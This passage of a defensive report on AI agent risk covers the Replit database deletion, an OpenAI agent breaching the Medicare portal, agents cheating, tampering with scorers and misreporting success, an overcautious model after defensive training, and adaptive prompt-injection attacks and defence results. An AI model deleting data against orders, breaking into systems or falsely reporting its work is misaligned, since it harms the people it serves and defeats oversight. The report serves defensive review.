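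The server that runs also has to be the version that was approved. PolicyLayer recommends pinning a server by its package's hash, a fingerprint calculated from the contents, because the same name can later refer to different code. Any change to the package changes the hash, and someone then has to approve the new version. PolicyLayer also recommends requiring new approval whenever a server changes its list of tools.

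Pinning a package works only if the organisation runs the server itself, because a vendor that runs the server can change it at any time. For a vendor-run server, the agent's software can save the approved tool descriptions, compare them with the current ones at each connection, and disable any tool whose description has changed. This would have stopped the fact-of-the-day attack. It would not detect a server that keeps its descriptions but starts returning malicious results, so the software still has to treat tool results as untrusted content.

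Pinned versions can become dangerous as they age. OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* records a flaw in a WhatsApp server that let any program running under the user's account send messages and read the user's files without logging in. The flaw affected versions before 0.2.1, so an organisation that had pinned one of them would have kept it. Someone therefore has to follow security notices for every approved server and review fixes by a set deadline.

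Waiting before installing ordinary updates also helps. Anyone who waited a day would have avoided Cline 2.3.0, which was available for only eight hours. Waiting would be risky when an update fixes a flaw attackers are already using, so urgent fixes need a faster review.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. One of the company's internal AI tools played a part, but there is little public evidence about its role, and most of that comes from Binance's own report.

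*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) describes an attack that began in September, when a fake recruiter persuaded an engineer to run malicious code on a work computer. On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and the internal AI tool to take over two colleagues' machines, one of which held a token for deploying software to the company's servers. Nine days later, they used credentials stolen from that machine to deploy the program that began the theft.

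Neither Muncaster nor AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports what the tool was for, what permissions it had or whether a model chose any of the harmful actions. Calling this a prompt injection would be a guess, because the attackers may simply have used the tool as its owner could.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal says the only new element of the attack was the use of the victim's own AI. He says the other steps, including the use of an overly broad deployment permission, did not require a model. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that the controls were too weak, although a company might rebuild anything an attacker had used. In EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026), the co-chief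 executive says Binance had loosened some permissions while adopting AI, but the article does not link those permissions to this tool.

If the tool acted through its own powerful account, running each call with the first engineer's permissions instead could have kept the attackers off the colleagues' machines. If that engineer already had access to those machines, the problem was the engineer's own permissions. Making the deployment token expire sooner would have helped only if the attackers had lost access to the machine that held it, because otherwise they could have waited for the next token.

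Before launch, a reviewer can test an internal agent for this weakness by signing in as an ordinary employee and trying to make the agent read a file or run a command on a colleague's computer.

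## Damage done by agents without an attacker

In the next two cases, each agent was working on a genuine request and chose the harmful action itself. As far as is known, no outsider planted any text, so a prompt injection filter would have had nothing to block.

### The deleted database at Replit

Replit sells an online service whose agent writes and runs software from a customer's descriptions. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin spent several days building an application with it and described the work in public posts. The agent could run commands on the production database, which held the application's live data. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the contents of the database, including records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

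Lemkin discovered the deletion quickly because he was using the agent himself. The agent had written that a rollback (restoring an earlier copy) was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and it worked. Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable. He said Replit would automatically keep development databases separate from production ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

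Lemkin's freeze was only text in the agent's context, whereas separate databases are a limit that software enforces. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) told 22 models not to cheat on hacking exercises. The strictest instruction listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and the instruction increased cheating in four models. Clear instructions are worth writing, but they can't be the only protection for a live database.

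### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The run was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent had internet access but no account or password for the website.

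The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. It then found a way to make the Medicare portal's server run commands sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of the program's files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or passwords, deleted anything or kept a way to regain access. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, 2026).

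The delays were more serious. The breach happened on 18 June US time, when it was early on 19 June in Canberra. The table counts from 18 June.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 84 |
| 11 September | Staff read the email in a daily check of the inbox | 85 |
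| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the national cyber security centre | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 93 |
| 24 September | The government announces it | 98 |

OpenAI found the breach only because it reviewed old runs after its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), the company wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, and later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A two-line warning in August could have let Services Australia fix the flaw four weeks earlier. Until it was fixed, anyone else could have found it.

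A list of approved websites might not have prevented this, because a statistics portal is an obvious place to look up medical spending and would probably have been on the list. A tool that could only fill in the portal's published search fields would have been safer. The operator could also have ended the run automatically after repeated refusals. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal's blocks had clearly been telling the agent "no", but nothing on OpenAI's side stopped the run in response.

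### What a cheating rate can tell a buyer

A company might hope to avoid such behaviour by choosing a better model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the testing company Gray Swan on 1 December 2026, compares how often agents built on 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's rate is the share of runs in which its agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent asked to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

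GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%, Grok 4.7 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is very unlikely to be due to chance, so buyers have good reason to avoid the worst performers. The vendor is a poor guide to a model's rate, since two Google models scored 8.0% and 62.8%.

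Small differences mean much less. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to that of Gemini 4 Neon. An average can also hide a serious weakness. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, which would badly mislead a buyer whose own task resembled that scenario. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which are more useful to a buyer than the ranking.

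The rate also doesn't measure how much damage an agent would do with a company's tools, or how well it resists attackers. Google's newest models were among the most resistant in Gray Swan's separate test of indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

Agents can behave quite differently in teams than alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. A company that runs agents in teams therefore has to test them in teams. It should probably also keep rejected work out of the record other agents read.

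### Rating the worst action of each tool

The damage from one bad choice depends mostly on the agent's tools. In their guidance, the six agencies advise "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted by the software vendor TinyFish. To apply this, a reviewer can write down the worst action each tool permits and assume that the agent will eventually take it. The reviewer has to work this out from the tool's permissions, not its purpose. Replit's agent had database access to build an application, but the same access let it delete live data.

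The next step is to rate each action by the harm it could do. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, of which 622 involve destructive actions. It grades harm as negligible, minor (a recoverable loss), significant (recoverable with real effort or expense) or severe (irreversible or critical). It rates 17.1% of the reports significant and 3.4% severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and a language model sorted them, so they don't show how often agents cause harm.

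A review should rate severity and reversibility separately. An email that reveals someone's job title can't be undone but does little harm, while losing a whole database is severe but reversible if there is a good backup. Suppose the hiring agent also gains tools for buying job adverts and deleting files.

| Tool | Worst action it permits | Severity | Can staff undo it? | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
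| Calendar lookup | Reads the titles of confidential meetings | Low | No | Return only free times |
| Status change | Rejects every applicant for a job | High | Yes, until the rejection letters go out | Preview, hourly limit, rollback, and a day's delay before letters |
| Email | Sends an applicant's health details to a rival | High | No | Approval of each message |
| Job adverts | Spends the whole recruitment budget | Medium | Only if the publisher gives refunds | Spending limit at the payment provider |
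| File deletion | Erases every CV and the backups | Severe | No | Ban |

A preview shows the effect of an action before it happens, such as "312 applicants will move from interview to rejected". Ordinary software has to calculate the preview from the actual request, because the model's description may be wrong. Code can then block any change to more than, say, 20 records without relying on a person to notice the number.

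Total damage depends on both the hourly limit and how long the problem goes unnoticed. With a limit of 20 status changes an hour, an agent could make 40 wrong changes if staff took two hours to notice, and 26,400 if they took 55 days, as long as OpenAI took to document the Medicare breach. Reviewers therefore need to plan limits and monitoring together.

A ban makes sense for an action that the agent doesn't need and staff can't undo. Instead of deleting unwanted files, the hiring agent can move them to a separate folder for staff to empty. This takes some storage and a few minutes of staff time a week. The same ratings cover errors from harmless memories, since a wrong rejection does the same damage whatever caused it.

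### What an approver can catch

The case for human approval is that a person can catch a mistake whatever its cause. The Frontier Model Forum lists flawed reasoning, misunderstood instructions and prompt injection as causes, and recommends confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions. An approver may also know something missing from the agent's context, for example that an applicant withdrew by phone. At Replit, a confirmation step enforced by software would probably have saved the database, because Lemkin had already said he wanted no changes.

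People tire of approving an agent's actions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. The increase may be due partly to fatigue and partly to trust earned through use. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so many seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That works for a programmer who is at the screen and can reverse a change, but stepping in after an agent has sent an email is too late.

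The Forum also doubts that anyone can review each output when many agents work in parallel, and warns that people who click through requests create an "illusion of oversight". Fewer requests would leave more time for each one. A recruiter who gets 100 requests a day and gives each one ten seconds spends about 17 minutes on them. If only the five irreversible actions need approval, the recruiter can spend more than three minutes on each in the same total time. Limits and rollback then have to contain any damage from the other 95 actions.

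An attentive approver can still approve the wrong thing, as in the WhatsApp demonstration, where the stolen messages were out of view. The agent's own account may also be false, even when nobody has attacked it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found severe misreporting of success in about 2%, or roughly 170. In one, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported the tests as converted. Other agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

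An agent's own account of what it did cannot replace checking. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the five models in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute would not admit to cheating when asked. Approvers therefore need to see the change itself, such as a deleted test, and evidence of an earlier approval has to come from the system that recorded it.

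An organisation can also test how well its approvers catch errors by slipping, say, 20 harmless but clearly wrong requests into a month's work. If a recruiter rejects 12 of them, a reviewer should assume that about 40% of such errors will get through, and probably more of the subtle ones. If that is too many for an irreversible action, the agent should lose the tool that performs it.

### Rollback and shutdown

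Staff have to practise a rollback before launch, using a realistic copy of the data. Lemkin could easily have believed the agent and given up on data that could still be restored. The exercise should measure how long restoration takes and how much recent work is lost. With nightly backups, a deletion at five in the afternoon destroys most of a day's work. The backups also need separate credentials, so that an agent that can delete the data can't also delete the backups.

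Restoring the hiring agent's database wouldn't recall a rejection letter or refund an advert. The restored records might also show that the letters had never gone out, and the agent could send them again. Staff therefore need a separate log of everything the agent has sent or bought to compare with the restored data.

A stop control has to work regardless of what the model outputs. It should block new tool calls, revoke the agent's credentials and cancel its scheduled tasks, including those of any agents it has started. Staff also need to know what happens to half-finished work. If the agent has changed 150 of 300 statuses when someone stops it, the software should be able to complete or reverse the whole batch.

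### Incident response before launch

In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents like the Medicare breach. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

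Under one definition, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's rules or security measures. Actions caused by prompt injection don't count, because an attacker instructed them. This distinction helps classify incidents afterwards, but when an alert goes off, staff may not know whether there was an attacker. Either way, they should start by stopping the agent and preserving the evidence.

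The table applies each practice to the hiring agent.

| Practice | What its owner needs at launch |
|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Narrow permissions, network limits, and automatic responses to foreseeable failures |
| 2. Readiness of staff | People on call, a severity scale and a completed drill |
| 3. Monitoring | Alerts for repeated refusals and unusual volumes |
| 4. Checking and securing the monitors | A test event that sets off each alert, and logs the agent can't edit |
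| 5. Evidence | Records of every tool call, and a set time for keeping them |
| 6. Mitigation and shutdown | A stop control that staff have tested and timed |
| 7. Containment before resuming | Written conditions for a restart and a named person to decide |
| 8. Contact with affected parties | Contact details and a draft first notice |
| 9. Notifying government | A list of the relevant authorities and legal deadlines |
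| 10. Sharing information publicly | A named person to decide; the rest can wait |

Eight of the practices concern detecting, responding to, recovering from or reporting an incident, but almost all of them require preparation before an incident happens. Logging is the clearest case, because staff can't recreate a record that the system never kept. OpenAI could trace the June breach in August only because it still had records of old runs.

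The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that causes no control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the hiring agent tries to delete a folder and the software refuses, the log should record a near-miss. The agent may have a permission problem, or its task may be impossible with the tools it has. The failed attempt to get non-public data before the Medicare breach might have served as a warning, but if the two events were minutes apart, only an automatic response would have been fast enough.

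Some of the agencies' advice, such as watching for unauthorised copies of a model's weights, matters more to companies that build or test frontier models. But their warning to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently applies to any capable agent with a shell or open internet access. They advise having both people and AI systems test controls before deployment, but using AI systems only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems.

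A drill should include cases where the agent harms someone other than its operator. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the agencies' recommended practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The agencies recommend a channel through which outsiders can report incidents to the agent's operator. Victims also need a working channel for receiving notices. In one case, OpenAI's email to Services Australia went unread for almost 36 hours. The operator should telephone as well as write, and should send a first notice as soon as it knows which system the agent entered.

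Before restarting the agent, its owner needs to know which permission or missing check allowed the incident, and to repeat the test to show that the fix works. If nobody can explain the agent's choice, the owner may still be able to restart the agent without the tool it misused. After the Replit deletion, for instance, an agent without access to production data could have kept building the application.

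## Testing prompt-injection defences

Narrow permissions and approvals limit what a hijacked agent can do. Other defences try to prevent the hijacking by changing the text the model receives, training the model differently or screening its input. None of these is guaranteed to work, because the model still receives instructions and data as one text, so a reviewer has to ask how often each one fails. In tests, one defence described here failed 1% of the time against one kind of attack and 99% of the time against another.

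The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal under stated test conditions.

### Marking, ranking and screening

The simplest defence is to mark untrusted text. Spotlighting adds special characters to untrusted text and tells the model to treat the marked text as data. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model reads the request last. Both need only a change to the prompt, so a company can use them with a model it rents from a vendor.

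A developer can also train a model to rank instructions by source, with the system prompt first, then the user, then documents and tool results. The training examples contain lower-ranked text that contradicts higher-ranked text, and the model learns to follow the higher-ranked source. A related method, SecAlign++, uses pairs of responses to a context that contains an injection. It trains the model to prefer the response that does the user's task over the one that obeys the injection.

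This training can make a model too cautious. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent instructed to change a password without further help from the user. The original model found the verification code through its tools and finished the job. After defensive training, the model stopped at that step and asked the user for the code. It had learned not to follow any instruction in a tool result, even when the user's task required it.

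Attack classifiers are separate, usually small models that read incoming text and block whatever looks like an injection. Their main drawback is false alarms. Roughly one in 1,400 CVs in the hireEZ collection contained actual instructions. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 14,000 CVs, it would catch nine of the ten malicious ones and flag about 140 honest applicants. If the software rejected flagged CVs automatically, the classifier would do more harm than most of the attacks.

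### Self-distillation in RAISED

Dhouib and colleagues designed RAISED to make a model resist injections without changing how it does ordinary work. They start with two copies of the same model, a frozen teacher and a student.

The frozen copy, which acts as the teacher, generates small tasks with working tools, solves them and writes injections for some of the tool results. Many tasks require following legitimate guidance in a tool result, such as an instruction to enter a code. The student is then trained on the same material, sometimes with the injections added, to predict what the teacher would have written without them.

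At each token, training compares the teacher's probabilities, q, with the student's, p, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the sum of q × ln(q/p) over the possible tokens, and it is zero when the two match. For example, the teacher, given clean text, might assign 90% to a token that begins a summary and 10% to one that begins an email, while an injection shifts the student to 30% and 70%. The divergence is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7), or about 0.79, and training adjusts the student to bring it towards zero. Because the student also trains on clean text, its ordinary answers stay close to the original model's.

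The team compared several defences on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with injections planted in tool results. The table shows the results for Gemma-4-12B, a small open-weight model.

| Defence | Tasks completed with no attack | User's task completed during an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 83.5% | 64.4% | 34.1% |
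| Spotlighting | 80.4% | 55.8% | 43.9% |
| PromptGuard 2 (classifier) | 84.5% | 42.9% | 16.1% |
| SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 74.8% | 1.1% |
| RAISED | 83.5% | 80.5% | 1.0% |

PromptGuard 2 appears not to reduce the agent's usefulness if you test it only on clean text. During attacks, however, the agent completed far fewer of its users' tasks with PromptGuard 2 than with no defence, probably because blocking a tool result also removes information the agent needs. Anyone who could plant text could therefore stop the agent from working without taking control of it.

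Prompt sandwiching did little damage here, but it cut Gemma's score from 57% to 33% on a separate test of harmless tool use. SecAlign++ reduced performance most on AgentDyn, a set of longer tasks that often require following instructions from third parties. The share of harmless tasks completed fell from 61.7% to 45.6% with SecAlign++, but only to 60.0% with RAISED.

Longer defensive training can damage a model's other abilities, which a test that measures only attack success would miss. Doubling the length of SecAlign++ training on another model, Nemotron, reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 4.0% to 0.7%, but it also reduced the model's score on a Python programming test from 64.6% to 13.4%.

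RAISED needs access to the model's weights, so a company renting a model can't apply it. It also preserves the original model's mistakes, such as choosing the wrong tool.

More importantly, all these results come from fixed attacks, written without taking the defence into account. The team also tried software that adapts its attacks to the model, but in most configurations its attacks never scored above zero, so it had nothing to learn from. Dhouib and colleagues rightly do not count this as evidence of robustness. RAISED may resist adaptive attacks, but earlier defences have a poor record against them.

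### How adaptive attacks changed the results

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises to beat a particular defence. In January 2025, NIST reported that newly developed attacks had raised the success rate against a test agent from 11% to 81%. The agent was the same, so the 11% mostly reflected the weakness of the older attacks.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested this much more widely. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and it attacked 12 published defences:

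- three that change the prompt (Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching and RPO)
- three that train the model (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign)
- four classifiers (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor)
- two that rely on a secret check (Data Sentinel and MELON)

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly protect against jailbreaks, in which the users themselves try to get forbidden content from the model. The other ten defences concern prompt injection.

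Most of the original evaluations used a fixed list of known attacks, or general attack software that nobody had adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead refined their attacks over repeated runs. In their search attack, a language model proposes several malicious texts, and software plants each one in the agent's input and runs the agent. A second model scores how close the agent came to the attacker's goal. The first model then receives the most promising texts, along with what the agent did, and writes new versions. The search could use up to 800 runs per scenario.

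The next table compares this search with AgentDojo's standard fixed attack.

| Defence | Harmless tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
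| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the adaptive search could hijack the model in three-quarters of scenarios. A company that relied on the fixed attack would have wrongly concluded that the model needed no protection.

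Training models to resist injection did no better. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the search reached 96%. Adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign cut the fixed attack's success rate to 1%, while the search succeeded 99% of the time. Another attack worked in every case tested against StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions separate from data. That attack often imitated messages from the system, and a model that ranks instructions by source can misjudge where such messages come from.

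MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON treats the call as the result of an injection. When the attacker's software had information about how MELON worked, it soon found injections that took effect only during the user's real task. On Llama 3.3, the attack success rate was 76% without this information and 95% with it.

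The two kinds of success rate in the table measure slightly different things. The fixed attack used one standard text, while the search counted as successful if it found a working text within 800 runs, so part of the increase comes from having more tries. But against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of the successful searches needed 13 runs or fewer. PIGuard raised that figure to 46, which would slow an attacker only a little.

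Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defences add no robustness, which seems slightly too harsh, since Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. Still, if an attack works in nearly half of scenarios, a company has the same need to limit the agent's tools. Nasr and colleagues also recognise that classifiers can block unsophisticated attacks.

A stronger objection is that the search could watch the agent's output and sometimes receive the classifier's confidence score. An applicant sending a CV to a company's private hiring agent sees neither. But an attacker can often buy the same product and practise on it. People also did well with less information than the search had, in a competition the team organised with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search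 attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

The team left out designs such as CaMeL, which set the agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, because their design would block the attacks in most of the chosen scenarios. The results therefore cover defences that leave the decision to a model.

### A competition against 13 models

Gray Swan ran a larger competition with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of the attempts succeeded.

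Each participant controlled part of one outside source, such as an email or a code file. They could see the conversation so far and knew which harmful action they had to make the agent take. In most scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to conceal the attack. In one scenario, a fake marketing email makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of a summary of urgent mail, so a user who reads only the summary would have no reason to suspect anything.

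Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded only 4.8% of the time.

The low figure for Opus 4.5 is a share of all attempts, including those by beginners and those that participants never submitted for judging. The result looks worse when counted by scenario, since participants found at least one successful attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted. The average is little reassurance to a company whose agent resembles one of those 13.

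The other 24 scenarios may also be vulnerable. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, or roughly 324 per scenario if spread evenly. Even with no successes in 324 independent attempts, the true attack success rate could be nearly 1%.

Attacks that succeeded on one model often worked on others too. Those that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time when the researchers reran them on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One template, with only small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios designed for the competition and on nine models. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on one strong model and try it on a company's agent without having practised on that agent.

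Dziemian and colleagues regard their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because real attackers usually know less about the conversation than the participants did. But the participants couldn't build up an attack over several turns, as real attackers might. The team includes people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, whose models were tested, although participants saw only random names for the models.

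Nearly all of these models have since been replaced, which is one reason Gray Swan repeats the competition with new scenarios. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026.

### Results for newer models

Indirect attacks, which arrive through tools, still succeed more often than direct attacks typed into a chat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes this difference for GPT-5.6. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones in OpenAI's tests. The 2.87% failure rate on indirect attacks is the one that matters for an agent that reads strangers' documents.

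Attack success rates can differ widely between two uses of the same model. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 found no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with Anthropic's extra safeguards.

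OpenAI's 2.87% and Anthropic's 17.8% can't be used to rank the companies, because the figures come from different attacks on agents doing different work. They also don't show how Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026, would perform. A buyer comparing those two with Gemini 4 needs the same attacks, tools, number of attempts and safeguards for all three. Gray Swan's separate injection test, in which Google's newest models were among the most resistant, is a better starting point for a shortlist than the companies' own percentages. The buyer still has to test the chosen model in its own system.

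### From a success rate to a risk

Suppose an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success regardless of how the others turn out. The chance that all 100 fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
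| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 2.87% | 25% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

A defence may still be vulnerable even if no attack succeeds in testing. If the true attack success rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no successes in 300 independent trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So 300 trials without a success rule out a rate of 1% or higher at 95% confidence, but not a rate just below 1%. The upper limit at this confidence level is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a success.

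Those trials also have to be independent. If a tester runs 30 attack texts ten times each, and each text either always works or never does, the 300 runs give only 30 independent results. If none succeed, the true success rate among such texts could still be almost 10%.

Adaptive attackers learn from failure, so their attempts are not independent. Suppose an attacker's first 50 attempts each have a 0.1% chance of success, but reveal a weakness that gives the next ten a 30% chance each. The attacker's overall chance of success is about 97%. Assuming 60 independent attempts at 0.1% would give an estimate of 6%.

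Repeated attacks can also succeed less often than they would if each attempt were independent. At 17.8% per attempt, independent attacks on Opus 4.6 would have had a 79% chance of at least one success within eight attempts. In Anthropic's test, it took 200 attempts to reach about 79%, probably because some scenarios were quickly compromised and others resisted almost every attempt. Reviewers therefore have to measure the risk by repeating the attacks, because they can't reliably calculate it from a single-attempt rate.

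### Why developers still value lower rates

Developers argue that a defence can reduce harm without stopping every attack. Google says that combining model training, classifiers, link filters and user confirmations forces attackers to use methods that are easier to detect or need more resources. SecurityWeek makes the same argument using results from Google DeepMind. In an email scenario, one adaptive attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind (2025) says that training the model against such attacks did not significantly affect its performance on normal tasks.

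The argument is sound when each successful attack does limited damage. If a company receives 100 attacks a year, cutting the success rate from 10% to 1% reduces the expected number of successes from ten to one. That is a worthwhile improvement for a hiring agent whose worst possible action is a wrong assessment that a recruiter will check.

It is much weaker when one success is enough to cause a disaster. In the same example, the chance of at least one success falls only from almost 100% to 63%. An agent that could send every applicant's file to a stranger would still be more likely than not to do so within a year. Forcing the attacker to make more attempts may not help much either, because sending another email takes almost no money or effort. It helps more if failed attempts set off an alert and staff can block the sender before an attempt succeeds.

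A reviewer can accept the developers' point and still refuse to rely on a probabilistic control alone to prevent a severe or irreversible action.

### What a test has to include

These results support six requirements for a test before launch.

| Requirement | What it means for the hiring agent |
|---|---|
| Test the complete system | Use the model, prompts, filters, tools and permissions that will go live, with invented applicants and accounts |
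| Cover every entry point | Plant attacks in CVs, emails, calendar invitations, policy pages, stored memories and tool descriptions |
| Use adaptive attackers | Tell the testers how the defences work and let them revise attacks after seeing the results |
| Repeat the attempts | Report success after one, ten and 100 attempts for each attacker's goal |
| Run harmless tasks | Measure ordinary recruiting work with the defences on and off |
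| Retest after changes | Repeat the test for a new model, prompt, tool, filter or source of documents |

Testers should take the attackers' goals from the list of each tool's worst actions. They have to keep the results for each goal and entry point separate, because an average can hide one weak entry point, and an attacker who finds it will keep using it.

The company needs 1,800 runs to test each of the six entry points 300 times. Software can do most of these, but people should also attack the agent, because human testers found weaknesses the automated search missed. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes automated attacks that must work across many conversations, and warns that "weak attacks do little to inform us". A company without this expertise can hire outside testers, but it should ask them for the percentage of attacks that succeeded,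 the number of attempts and the best attack they found.

Testers should use ordinary code to check whether an attack succeeded, based on the database and the log of sent messages rather than the agent's final answer. Someone should then read a sample of the successes and failures, because Nasr and colleagues found that their attack software sometimes scored highly by exploiting flaws in the scoring without achieving the attacker's goal.

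The harmless tasks need to include some in which the agent must act on what a document tells it, such as a policy page that requires a second interviewer for senior jobs. Otherwise, the test would miss the kind of failure that Dhouib and colleagues found with the verification code. The test also needs enough tasks to distinguish the defence's effect from chance. If an agent completes 84% of 200 tasks without a defence and 77% of another 200 with it, the difference could be due to chance. Using the same tasks with and without the defence, and running each more than once, gives a clearer answer.

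The company should decide which results would block the launch before it sees any test results. For a reversible action that would do little harm, it might accept a low attack success rate and monitor the agent. If testers can cause a severe and irreversible action even once, the company should remove the tool or restrict it with a deterministic control. Rewording the prompt until that attack stops working would only protect the system against the attack already tested.

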